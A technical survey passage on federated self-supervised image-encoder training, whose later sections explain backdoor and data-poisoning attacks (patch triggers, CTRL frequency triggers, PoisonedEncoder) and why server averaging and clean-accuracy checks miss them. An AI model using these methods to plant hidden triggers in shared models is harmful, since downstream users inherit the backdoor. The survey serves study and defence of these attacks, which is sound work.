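# Federated self-supervised learning and its poisoning by a minority of clients

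## How clients without labels train a shared encoder

Federated self-supervised learning (FSSL) trains one neural network on unlabelled images held by many separate parties, without the parties sharing those images. The parties, called clients, may be phones, street cameras or hospitals. The network they train is an encoder, which turns an input (nearly always an image in this research) into a list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. With ResNet-18, a common choice of network, the list has 512 numbers. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images of similar things. Someone who wants to tell trucks from ships can then train a small classifier on top of the encoder with a modest number of labelled examples, and someone else can use the same encoder to classify traffic signs.

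McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones and tablets, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too large to collect in a data centre. The clients keep their data and send only model weights. The paper's examples came with a kind of label, since the next word in typed text serves as the label for the words before it, and users label photos by deleting or sharing them. Most images have no such labels, so self-supervised learning creates a training task from the images themselves.

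The server receives weights but not data, so it cannot directly check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore send weights that plant hidden behaviour in the shared encoder, and any classifier later built on that encoder may inherit it.

### One round of training

A server coordinates the work in rounds. At the start of round $t$ it broadcasts the current global encoder, with weights $\theta^t$, to a selection of clients $S^t$. Each selected client $i$ starts from those weights, makes a few passes over its own unlabelled images $D_i$, and ends up with changed weights $\theta_i^t$, which it uploads. The server then forms the next global encoder by federated averaging (FedAvg), the rule of McMahan and colleagues:

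$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i \in S^t} p_i\,\theta_i^t, \qquad p_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j \in S^t}|D_j|}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of images that client $i$ holds, so $p_i$ is its share of all the images in that round. The server applies the formula to each weight of the network separately and repeats the round until the encoder stops improving. Some papers write the step differently. In *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each client sends the difference between its new weights and the old ones, and the server adds the average difference, times a learning rate, to the old encoder. This gives the same result when all clients hold the same number of images and the learning rate is 1.

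In *EmInspector*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, equally among 25 simulated clients. In each round the server picked 10 clients at random, and each trained for ten passes over its 2,000 images. Every selected client therefore had an averaging weight $p_i$ of 0.1. If five of the 25 clients are malicious, an average of two take part in each round, and together they contribute a fifth of the new encoder. The benign majority dilutes their contribution, which is why some later attacks focus on keeping their effect after averaging.

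Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks may not produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training two networks on separate sets of 600 images and mixing their weights in varying proportions. The mixtures were bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the plain average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point and sends every selected client the same global encoder at the start of each round. Any malicious client among them therefore has an up-to-date copy of the model it wants to corrupt.

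The rule requires very little information about where an update came from. McMahan and colleagues considered this good for privacy, since clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. It also means that plain FedAvg has no step for detecting an odd update. The server cannot check $|D_i|$ by counting the images, because they stay with the client, but this number makes no difference in experiments where all clients have datasets of equal size.

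### Learning from images without labels

In most FSSL research the local training is contrastive learning. SimCLR, a method from Google that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced for ordinary centralised training, has the simplest version. A client that uses it goes through these steps:

1. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each one. SimCLR crops a random part and scales it back up, distorts the colours, and blurs.
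2. The encoder $f$ turns each view $x$ into an embedding $h = f(x)$.
3. A projection head $g$, a small extra network with one hidden layer, turns the embedding into a shorter vector $z = g(h)$. The training loss applies to $z$. The head improves the embeddings underneath it, and after training the user throws it away and keeps only $f$.
4. The two views of one image form a positive pair. Views of different images form negative pairs. In a batch of 128 images each view thus has one positive partner and 254 negatives.
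5. The client adjusts the weights of $f$ and $g$ by gradient descent so that positive pairs become more similar and negative pairs less so.

Chen and colleagues observed that crops of one photo usually share a colour distribution, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about shapes. Distorting the colours prevents this.

Most contrastive methods use some form of the InfoNCE loss. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe it as a lookup task: given one view, find its partner among many candidates. With similarity written out, the loss for one view is

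$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+)/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_i)/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the view in question, $k_+$ is the vector of its positive partner, and $k_1$ to $k_K$ are the vectors of the $K$ negatives. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The temperature $\tau > 0$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among the $K+1$ candidates would assign to the positive partner, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1.

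Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and 0 to two negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1, which add up to 8.27. The fraction is 6.05/8.27, or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the second negative's similarity rose to 0.8, the loss would more than double, to about 0.70. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would make all three similarities equal, so the fraction would fall to one third and the loss would rise to about 1.10. The negatives therefore discourage a constant output, which would otherwise be the easiest way to make positive pairs agree.

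None of this requires labels, but without them some pairs are wrong. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four random crops of a single dog photo that a viewer would label dog, ship, fog and blanket. Negative pairs can also be wrong, since two different photos may both show trucks. This happens often in a federation. If a client holds equal numbers of images from only two classes, about half of the negatives for any view share its class.

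### SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam

Four methods are common in the attack literature. SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch and passes both views through the same encoder. MoCo (He and colleagues) also needs negatives but keeps them in a queue from earlier batches. It computes them with a second encoder, a slowly moving average of the first, which allows many negatives without a huge batch. BYOL and SimSiam need no negatives. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, introduced BYOL, in which an online network with an extra predictor is trained to predict the output of a target network for the other view. The target network is again a slow average of the online one. SimSiam keeps the predictor but drops the slow average, so both views pass through the same encoder.

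Without negatives, a method needs another way to stop the encoder from giving the same output for every input. SimSiam relies on a stop-gradient, so each training step treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target and adjusts the network only through the other. When Chen and He (2020) removed only this operation in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the outputs became constant. Accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

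In *Divergence-aware Federated Self-Supervised Learning*, Zhuang, Wen and Zhang (2022) ran all four methods in one federated framework. Clients uploaded the online encoder and, if the method had one, the predictor. They did not upload the slowly averaged second network used in MoCo and BYOL. The experiments used five clients and 100 rounds, and each client held only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

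| Method | Negatives | Second view passes through | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes, from the batch | the same encoder | 78.09% | 55.58% |
| MoCo (version 2) | yes, from a queue | a slow average of the encoder | 79.14% | 57.47% |
| BYOL | no | a slow average of the encoder | 79.44% | 57.51% |
| SimSiam | no | the same encoder | 76.27% | 48.94% |

BYOL comes first, but it leads MoCo by 0.30 points on CIFAR-10 and its own result varied by 0.99 points, so the order of those two means little. SimSiam's gap on CIFAR-100 is real. Zhuang and colleagues also found that federation changes how the methods behave. BYOL still worked without the stop-gradient, which they attribute to the server replacing the online encoder every round and so keeping it different from the target network. SimSiam collapsed without the stop-gradient, as it does in centralised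 training.

Contrastive learning is one of several options. In *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026), clients hide a large part of each microscope image and train the encoder and a decoder to fill in the missing patches. *Federated Self-Supervised Modulation Classification under Non-IID and Imbalanced Data* (2025) uses FedAvg to train an encoder for radio signals, and *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026) describes federated clustering as a second main line of work on unlabelled data. However, the attacks on FSSL mostly target contrastive image encoders, so their results can't be assumed to hold for these other designs without further tests.

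### Testing the encoder with a small labelled set

An encoder doesn't classify images by itself, so researchers usually measure its quality by linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, compute the embeddings of labelled images, train a linear classifier on these embeddings, and measure its accuracy on new images. A classifier trained with labels on top of a frozen encoder is called a downstream classifier. Training one after every round would take too long, so Huang and colleagues tracked progress with a faster method, which predicts an image's class by a vote among the images with the nearest embeddings.

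The labelled images don't have to resemble the ones the clients trained on. Qian and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-100, which has no traffic sign class, and then built a classifier for the 43 classes of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Without any attack, the classifier reached 76.73% accuracy.

Instead of freezing the encoder, a user can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train its weights on the labelled data, as the diatom classification project does. Fine-tuning might weaken hidden behaviour that a frozen encoder would keep. Huang and colleagues listed fine-tuned downstream models as future work.

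### Simulating clients whose data differ

In practice, clients hold different kinds of images. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's images come from the same distribution, and non-IID otherwise. Public datasets are not divided by client, so researchers use the class labels to give each client a different mix of images, then hide the labels from the clients.

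The simplest way to make clients' data differ is to limit the number of classes each client holds. With BYOL on CIFAR-10, Zhuang and colleagues measured 84.20% accuracy when each of the five clients had all ten classes, 82.82% with four classes each and 79.44% with two. Most of the drop came between four classes and two. Qian and colleagues likewise gave each client two classes of CIFAR-10 or four of CIFAR-100. They could not split STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images by class, so they drew each client's images at random, and their STL-10 results therefore describe clients with similar data.

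The other method uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions that add up to one. The researcher draws class proportions for each client, such as 70% cats, 25% ships and 5% everything else, and fills the client's dataset to match. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the proportions are. According to *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), all clients have the same mixture as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and each client holds a single random class as $\alpha$ goes to 0. *HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack dropped from 77.23% at $\alpha = 10$ to 68.95% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

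Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. The 2019 paper multiplies $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, so with ten equal classes, each class has a parameter of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full $\alpha$ and calls 0.5 severe. With ten equal classes, the same unevenness would be $\alpha = 5$ in the 2019 paper's notation.

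### What an attacker wants, and why flipping labels is no use

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model assigns inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has picked, the target class, and handles all other inputs normally. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used "yield sign" as the target class for traffic signs. With a white square as the trigger, a successful backdoor would make a classifier label any sign with the square as a yield sign and classify clean signs as accurately as before.

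Two numbers measure how well the attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the classifier's accuracy on images without a trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged ACC, because a drop in accuracy might prompt someone to investigate. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third aim, that the backdoor persist through further rounds of training and averaging.

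The ASR is usually above zero even without an attack. With ten balanced classes, a classifier that ignored the trigger would still put roughly a tenth of the images into the target class. Qian and colleagues measured a no-attack ASR of 13.03% on CIFAR-10, 8.76% on STL-10 and 0.75% on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues got 30.87% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, where the target was the digit one and the classifier was right on only 61% of clean images. An ASR of 40% would therefore be a large increase on CIFAR-100 but a fairly small one on SVHN.

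Backdoors are targeted attacks. An untargeted attack aims to make the shared model worse for everybody or to keep training from converging, and its victims can see the damage in the ordinary accuracy figures (ACC). A good backdoor doesn't change those figures, so a server that monitors only ACC will miss it.

Attackers also differ in what they control. In data poisoning, the attacker can alter only the training images, for example by pasting the trigger onto some of them, and the client's software then trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker fully controls the malicious client and can replace the loss function, train for longer, or rescale the weights before uploading them. The attacks of Huang and colleagues and of Qian and colleagues both assume model poisoning, which gives the attacker more power. Qian and colleagues' attacker, however, does not know the benign clients'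 models or the server's rule for combining them, and controls fewer than half of the clients.

In supervised federated learning, a malicious client can plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger onto pictures of ships, changing their labels to "truck", and training as usual. The model then learns to associate the trigger with the label. This method doesn't work in FSSL because the client's images have no labels to change, the InfoNCE loss doesn't use labels, and the encoder outputs an embedding rather than a class. Classes enter only later, when somebody else trains a downstream classifier without the attacker's involvement.

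The attacker can still influence where the encoder places an image. If triggered images get embeddings close to those of real trucks, a classifier trained to recognise trucks from their embeddings will label the triggered images as trucks too, even though its own training data were clean. The attacker must therefore bring the two sets of embeddings together without labels that show which images are trucks.

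## Why one encoder for many tasks and architectures is attractive

An attacker gains from corrupting an encoder only if other people build on it, and they have several reasons to do so. Phones and street cameras produce huge numbers of images that nobody labels. *Federated Self-supervised Learning for Heterogeneous Clients* (Makhija, Ho and Ghosh, 2022) gives two more examples: hospitals with private medical images, and sensors that record continuously. The owners can neither pool such data nor pay experts to annotate much of it. Zhuang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning from Decentralized Data*, expect images from the place where a model will be used to suit the model better than images from the internet.

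An encoder trained on these images reduces the number of labels needed later. In the paper that compared SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, Zhuang and colleagues held back 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (1%), trained encoders on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on the 500 images with their labels. An encoder that one client trained alone reached 61.37% accuracy, while one that five clients trained jointly using BYOL and FedAvg reached 70.48%. Ordinary supervised federated learning does badly with so few labels. In *Federated Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2020) gave five clients labels for 1% of their images and trained a classifier with FedAvg. It reached 17.72% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

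The same encoder can also serve tasks that nobody had in mind during training. *AdaDINO* (2026) starts from this property and describes single frozen encoders, trained centrally without labels, that perform competitively on many different tasks. Some evidence suggests that federated encoders transfer too. In *L-DAWA*, Rehman, Gao and colleagues (2023) had ten clients train an encoder on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, and then built a CIFAR-10 classifier on the frozen encoder. With plain FedAvg, the classifier reached 77.46% accuracy. The best FedAvg result in the same paper was 71.36% when the clients had trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so training on a larger and more varied dataset helped more than training on CIFAR-10.

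The advantage shrinks when labels are plentiful. Zhuang, Gan and colleagues trained encoders on Mini-ImageNet, another subset of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on all the labelled images of CIFAR-100. Starting from random weights gave 70.52%, from a single client's encoder 75.14%, and from their federated encoder 75.60%. Pre-training added about five points, less than half a point of which came from federation.

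More clients don't automatically make a better encoder. Using BYOL and FedAvg with 2,500 images per client, Zhuang and colleagues measured 65.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five clients and 63.95% with twenty, although the twenty clients held four times as many images in total. Giving each of the five clients 10,000 images raised accuracy to 78.25%. Judging by these figures, a federation of a few hospitals with large archives is more promising than one of many phones with small albums.

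An encoder's user must also train a classifier. *FedBST* (2026) presents this as a limitation of earlier work and trains a classifier on unlabelled clients directly, using both the images it classifies confidently and the ambiguous ones. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* gets provisional labels from CLIP, a public model trained on images with captions. Both approaches suit a federation whose classes are already known, but a reusable encoder makes more sense when the later tasks are not yet decided.

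### Two meanings of "architecture-agnostic"

Researchers use "architecture-agnostic" in two senses. Often they mean only that the training procedure works with any backbone, the main network inside the encoder. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes self-supervised methods as independent of architecture in this sense because they work with both convolutional networks and transformers. A federation can choose ResNet-18 or the larger ResNet-50, but every client must then use the same one. FedAvg averages each weight with its counterpart in the other clients' networks, and most of ResNet-50's 23 million weights have no counterpart among ResNet-18's 11 million.

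In the stronger sense, which Makhija and colleagues use, the clients themselves run different networks. A hospital with a GPU cluster might train a large encoder while a clinic trains a small one. The server can't average their weights, so the clients have to learn from each other through their networks' outputs.

When clients share an architecture, a malicious client's weights enter the global encoder directly. When architectures differ, the client can influence the global encoder only through embeddings or a further round of training on the server, and some designs have no global encoder.

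### When every client trains the same network

Zhang and colleagues' FedCA was an early attempt to improve on plain averaging by addressing two problems. A client that has only images of cats and dogs doesn't learn where to place cars in the embedding space. Even clients with similar data can learn embeddings that are rotated relative to each other, because the contrastive loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, which rotation doesn't change. When Zhang and colleagues gave two clients similar data, the two encoders' embeddings of the same test images differed by angles of more than 20°.

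For the first problem, each FedCA client uploads its weights and the projection-head outputs for its own images. The server averages the weights with FedAvg and pools the outputs into a shared dictionary, from which clients take 1,024 extra negatives. The client with cats and dogs can now push its images away from other clients' cars. For the second problem, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on public images and penalised each client when its outputs for 3,200 of those images differed from the model's. The angles fell below 10° after ten rounds. The alignment alone added 1.4 points of accuracy, and the dictionary alone added about 2.5.

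FedCA's dictionary weakens privacy, because clients share features of individual private images. Zhuang, Gan and colleagues criticised FedCA for this and proposed FedU, which shares only weights. FedU uses BYOL, so each client has an encoder and a predictor, and the server averages both with FedAvg. Every client adopts the averaged encoder, but adopts the averaged predictor only if its own encoder stayed close to the global one during the previous local training. Otherwise it keeps its own predictor. The reasoning is that the last layers of a network depend most on the particular classes in the data.

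FedEMA, from Zhuang and colleagues, extends this idea to the encoder. Instead of replacing its weights $\theta_i$ with the new global weights $\theta^t$, a client mixes the two:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \mu\,\theta_i + (1-\mu)\,\theta^t, \qquad \mu = \min\left(\lambda\,\lVert \theta^t - \theta_i\rVert,\; 1\right)$$

The further apart the two encoders are, the more of its own weights the client keeps. By default, the system sets $\lambda$ separately for each client so that $\mu$ starts at 0.7. If the distance later halves, $\mu$ falls to 0.35 and the client takes 65% of its weights from the global encoder. The client updates its predictor in the same way.

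L-DAWA changes the server's rule instead. For each layer $l$, the server computes the cosine similarity between the client's weights and those of the last global encoder, and uses it to scale the client's contribution:

$$\theta^{t+1,(l)} = \frac{1}{|S^t|}\sum_{i\in S^t} \cos\!\left(\theta^{t,(l)},\theta_i^{t,(l)}\right)\theta_i^{t,(l)}$$

A layer whose direction has changed a lot since the previous one gets less weight. The weight doesn't depend on how many images a client reports, so a client can't gain influence by exaggerating that number, as it could under FedAvg.

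The table compares each system with plain averaging of the same self-supervised method. In every experiment, clients held different mixes of classes. The FedU row comes from the FedEMA paper, which tested FedU and FedEMA under the same conditions. The L-DAWA rows are for SimCLR.

| System | Clients per round | CIFAR-10: plain → system | CIFAR-100: plain → system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedCA | 5 of 5 | 64.06% → 68.01% | 38.70% → 42.34% |
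| FedU | 5 of 5 | 79.44% → 80.52% | 57.51% → 57.21% |
| FedEMA | 5 of 5 | 79.44% → 83.34% | 57.51% → 61.78% |
| FedEMA | 5 of 20 | 74.92% → 75.77% | 47.09% → 52.78% |
| FedEMA | 8 of 80 | 63.28% → 64.19% | 41.58% → 43.05% |
| L-DAWA | 10 of 10 | 71.07% → 75.60% | 43.85% → 49.88% |
| L-DAWA | 10 of 100 | 68.66% → 68.20% | 44.59% → 45.04% |

With a handful of clients that take part in every round, FedCA, FedEMA and L-DAWA gain about four to six points, but most of the gain disappears with 80 or 100 clients. This may be because, in FedEMA, a client that sat out the previous round starts from the global encoder, as in plain averaging. When the server picks 8 of 80 clients at random, only about one in ten took part the round before, so FedEMA rarely mixes local and global encoders. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that with millions of phones, FedEMA would become plain BYOL with FedAvg.

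Longer training also narrows the gap. In a separate series of runs, FedEMA led plain averaging by 1.70 points after 100 rounds and by 0.42 after 400, so part of its benefit seems to be faster convergence.

FedU's gain is less clear. Its 1.08-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between runs of plain BYOL, and it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. In the same paper, FedU was ahead by about two points on both datasets with ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18. In their own test of the predictor rule, Zhuang, Gan and colleagues reported a gain of around five points over always adopting the averaged predictor, but they used one local pass per round instead of five.

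Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. For plain averaging with SimCLR and ResNet-50 on five clients that held two classes each, Zhang and colleagues measured 64.06% and Zhuang and colleagues measured 80.37%. This 16-point difference is four times FedCA's gain over plain averaging, and the higher of the two results beats FedCA itself by 12 points. Zhang and colleagues report 100 passes over the data, whereas Zhuang and colleagues ran 100 rounds of five passes, or 500 in total, which may explain much of the difference. FedU's published 15-point lead over FedCA has the same weakness, since the FedCA figures in that comparison match those in FedCA's own paper.

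### When clients train different networks

Outside self-supervised learning, a common way to connect different networks is knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this suits mixed architectures because classifiers for the same classes produce outputs of the same size, whatever their architecture, and clients can compare outputs on public images without revealing their weights. The public images can come from a different dataset from the clients' own, as when CIFAR-10 stands in for CIFAR-100. Encoders are harder to connect this way because they have no classes in common, and their embeddings may differ in length or be rotated relative to one another.

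Makhija and colleagues' Hetero-SSFL handles this by comparing similarities between images instead of the embeddings themselves. The server sends every client the same unlabelled public images, 5,000 in the experiments. Each client returns its embeddings of them, and the server uses these to compute the similarity between every pair of images for each client. It averages these similarities over the clients and sends the result back. During local training, each client adds a penalty to its usual self-supervised loss if its own similarities differ from the average.

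The comparison uses a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $A_i$ and $A_j$ are two clients' embeddings of the same images, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A_i,A_j) = \frac{\lVert A_j^{\top}A_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_i^{\top}A_i\rVert_F\,\lVert A_j^{\top}A_j\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one client's embeddings doesn't change it, and the two sets of embeddings can have different lengths.

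Hetero-SSFL produces one encoder per client and no global encoder. With a mix of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 clients that held different classes, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.29%, compared with 78.1% for plain averaging of BYOL when every client used ResNet-34. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.7% and 58.1%. The 12-point gain on CIFAR-10 is far larger than any in the table above, and there are reasons to doubt that it would carry over. Hetero-SSFL learned from the public images, which plain averaging did not use. Its lead over FedEMA on CIFAR-100 shrank from 5.9 points with five clients to 1.3 with a hundred. Some of the paper's baselines are also odd. When clients had similar data, plain BYOL scored 23.8% on CIFAR-100, whereas Zhuang and colleagues got 54.24%.

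A user who wants to download a single encoder needs a different design. *Resource-Aware Federated Self-Supervised Learning with Global Class Representations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents one called FedMKD. Clients upload their weights, as in FedAvg, but instead of averaging them, the server runs each uploaded encoder on 4,000 public images and combines the outputs into one target per image. The server then trains the global encoder with a self-supervised loss on the public images and a distillation loss that pulls its output for each image towards the target. Finally, the server adjusts each client's encoder towards the global one and sends the adjusted encoder back.

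How the server combined the clients' outputs determined whether they improved the global encoder. For each image, FedMKD gives more weight to clients whose output resembles the global encoder's current output. In a test on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 clients, three VGG-9 clients (an older and simpler convolutional design) and two classes per client, the global encoder reached 64.81% accuracy. Training on the 4,000 public images alone gave 51.09%. When Li and colleagues weighted all clients equally, accuracy fell to 46.14%, lower than without any clients.

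Plain weight averaging can't run with these clients, so the 13.7-point gain over training without clients is the most useful measure of what the federation added. Li and colleagues also tested Hetero-SSFL in their setting and got 59.13%, far below its original 90.29%, but they used weaker networks and a different mix of clients. FedMKD scaled poorly in another test, where its accuracy dropped from 67.79% with five clients to 53.85% with thirty. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to each client having less data.

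### Simulations, medical images and encoders in real use

All six systems ran in simulation. The researchers divided public datasets among 5 to 100 simulated clients and trained the models on laboratory hardware. Makhija and colleagues used a single machine with four GPUs. The experiments didn't involve practical problems such as phones running out of battery during a round or hospitals having to approve uploads. The results therefore show that the training methods can work, but provide little evidence about running a federation.

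More recent work has moved to larger models and specialised images. *Federated Foundation Model for GI Endoscopy Images* (2025) trains an encoder across clients by hiding patches of endoscopy images and reconstructing them, then adapts it to three tasks in analysing the digestive tract. Reusing one encoder is attractive here because labelling the images requires a specialist. Large encoders may need more resources than some clients have, so *Resource-efficient Layer-wise Federated Self-supervised Learning* (2024) trains the network in parts to reduce the resources required.

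*Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026), which trains on microscope images, reports that even an institution with a large archive gained from sharing with smaller ones in a simulated federation. Accuracy also rose as the amounts of data became more unequal, apparently because FedAvg gave the largest archives more influence. Rehman and colleagues had blamed that weighting for poor results, but in their tests the clients' classes and dataset sizes varied together. Weighting by size may well help when the biggest client also has varied images.

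The self-supervised image encoders in wide use, such as Meta's DINOv2, were trained centrally on large image collections. They are an alternative to federated encoders, because a company can install a finished encoder on its devices instead of training one across them. *AdaDINO* takes this approach and adapts such encoders to run on small devices with less energy. The case for federated training is strongest where private images look unlike anything public, as in endoscopy. The CIFAR experiments can't show how large that advantage is, because everyday pictures of cats and trucks are already easy to collect.

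### The cost of building on someone else's encoder

A person who downloads an encoder inherits any flaws from its training and usually can't inspect how it was trained. *Franca* (2025) introduces an open image encoder and compares it with eight well-known encoders by whether their developers published the model, the training code and the data. It presents full openness as the exception. Franca's developers released all three, so an outsider can search the training images for suspicious patterns.

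A federation whose clients keep their images private can't offer this, because it can publish only its code and the final weights. Keeping the clients' uploads would only partly help an investigator, since an upload records the result of local training, not the images or the loss that produced it.

The user can test the encoder on their own labelled images, but this exposes a backdoor only if some of those images contain the trigger. Retraining the classifier with clean labels doesn't remove the backdoor, because the encoder stays frozen.

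## Poisoned images alone: attacks on centrally trained encoders carried into a federation

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder by adding pictures to its training set, without using labels or changing the training code. The attacker knows what those pictures show, even if nobody else has labelled them. Research on such attacks began with centrally trained encoders, whose owners collect images from the web automatically, so an attacker only has to post pictures online. In a federation, the pictures could come from a malicious client or from an honest one that downloads them. Training with the ordinary contrastive loss then installs the backdoor, provided the pictures cause it to move the trigger's representation towards those of the target class.

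### Trigger and target in the same picture

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted a small coloured square at random positions on images of the target class and left all other images unchanged. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 1,300 images per class, and put the square on half the images of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder as usual, trained a linear classifier on its features using 1% of the labels, and then pasted the square on all 5,000 validation images.

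With BYOL, the classifier wrongly put an average of 1,442 of these images in the target class, about 29% of those that belonged elsewhere. With an encoder trained on clean data, the average was 15. MoCo v2 gave 461 errors, or about 9%. Clean accuracy didn't fall in either case. The averages cover ten pairs of trigger and target class, and the results varied widely. BYOL produced 289 errors when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 3,682 when it was a gas mask.

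Saha and colleagues explain the effect as follows. Suppose the target class is Rottweiler. The loss rewards the encoder for giving two views of a poisoned picture similar embeddings, and a square that looks the same in both views is an easy feature to match, so the encoder becomes good at detecting it. Since the square appears only in training pictures of Rottweilers, the encoder learns to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance.

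A rival explanation is that a random crop may catch the square in one view and miss it in the other, so the loss pulls the square towards a plain Rottweiler. Saha and colleagues tested this by always making one view from the poisoned picture and the other from its clean original. Errors with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder, so the attack seems to need the square in both views.

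Two older self-supervised methods that don't compare views, Jigsaw and RotNet, were almost immune, but their clean accuracy was only about 20%. Errors rose from 13 to 82 for a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches as the diatom and endoscopy encoders do. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that whole model on labelled images, which could also have weakened the backdoor.

A pasted square is easy to crop out or distort. When Li, Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the ASR was 33% to 53% with the square in random positions and about 11%, roughly chance, with it always in the lower right corner. Their own attack, CTRL, replaces the square with a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. CTRL creates the pattern by strengthening certain frequencies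 in the colour channels, where people hardly notice the change.

Li and colleagues use a simplified model to show how the loss links this pattern to the target class. Let $x$ be a target-class image, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger added. They assume that the embedding of $x_*$ is a mixture, $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. Write $s(a,b)$ for the similarity between the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, measured by their dot product, and mark the second view with a plus sign. Training then tries to increase

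$$s(x_*,x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2\,s(x,x^+) + \alpha^2\,s(r,r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[s(x,r^+) + s(r,x^+)\big]$$

The first term matches the target-class image with itself, and the second matches the trigger with itself. The last term matches the trigger with the target-class image, so the encoder can increase the total by moving the two together. This term's factor is 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A trigger that is too strong should therefore fail, just as one that is too faint does.

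Li and colleagues observed this pattern as they strengthened the trigger. The share of target-class images among the nearest neighbours of triggered images rose to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate (ASR) also rose and fell, with a delay. In a supervised attack with the same kind of trigger, the ASR rose to nearly 100% and stayed there.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL reached an ASR of 85.3% against SimCLR, 74.9% against SimSiam and 61.9% against BYOL. But Li and colleagues left out Gaussian blur, a standard SimCLR augmentation that weakens the trigger much more than cropping does. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured CTRL's ASR against SimCLR as 22.0% with blur and 81.1% without it.

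### Trigger and target in separate crops

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) joins the image to be misclassified with a reference image of the target class, either side by side or one above the other. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each half. The loss then pulls the embeddings of the two views together because it treats them as versions of a single image.

They describe the attacker's problem as a pair of nested optimisations. Let $X_c$ be the clean training images, $X_p$ the poisoned ones, and $P$ the set of pairs $(x, x_r)$ of a chosen input and a reference image from its target class. The attacker wants

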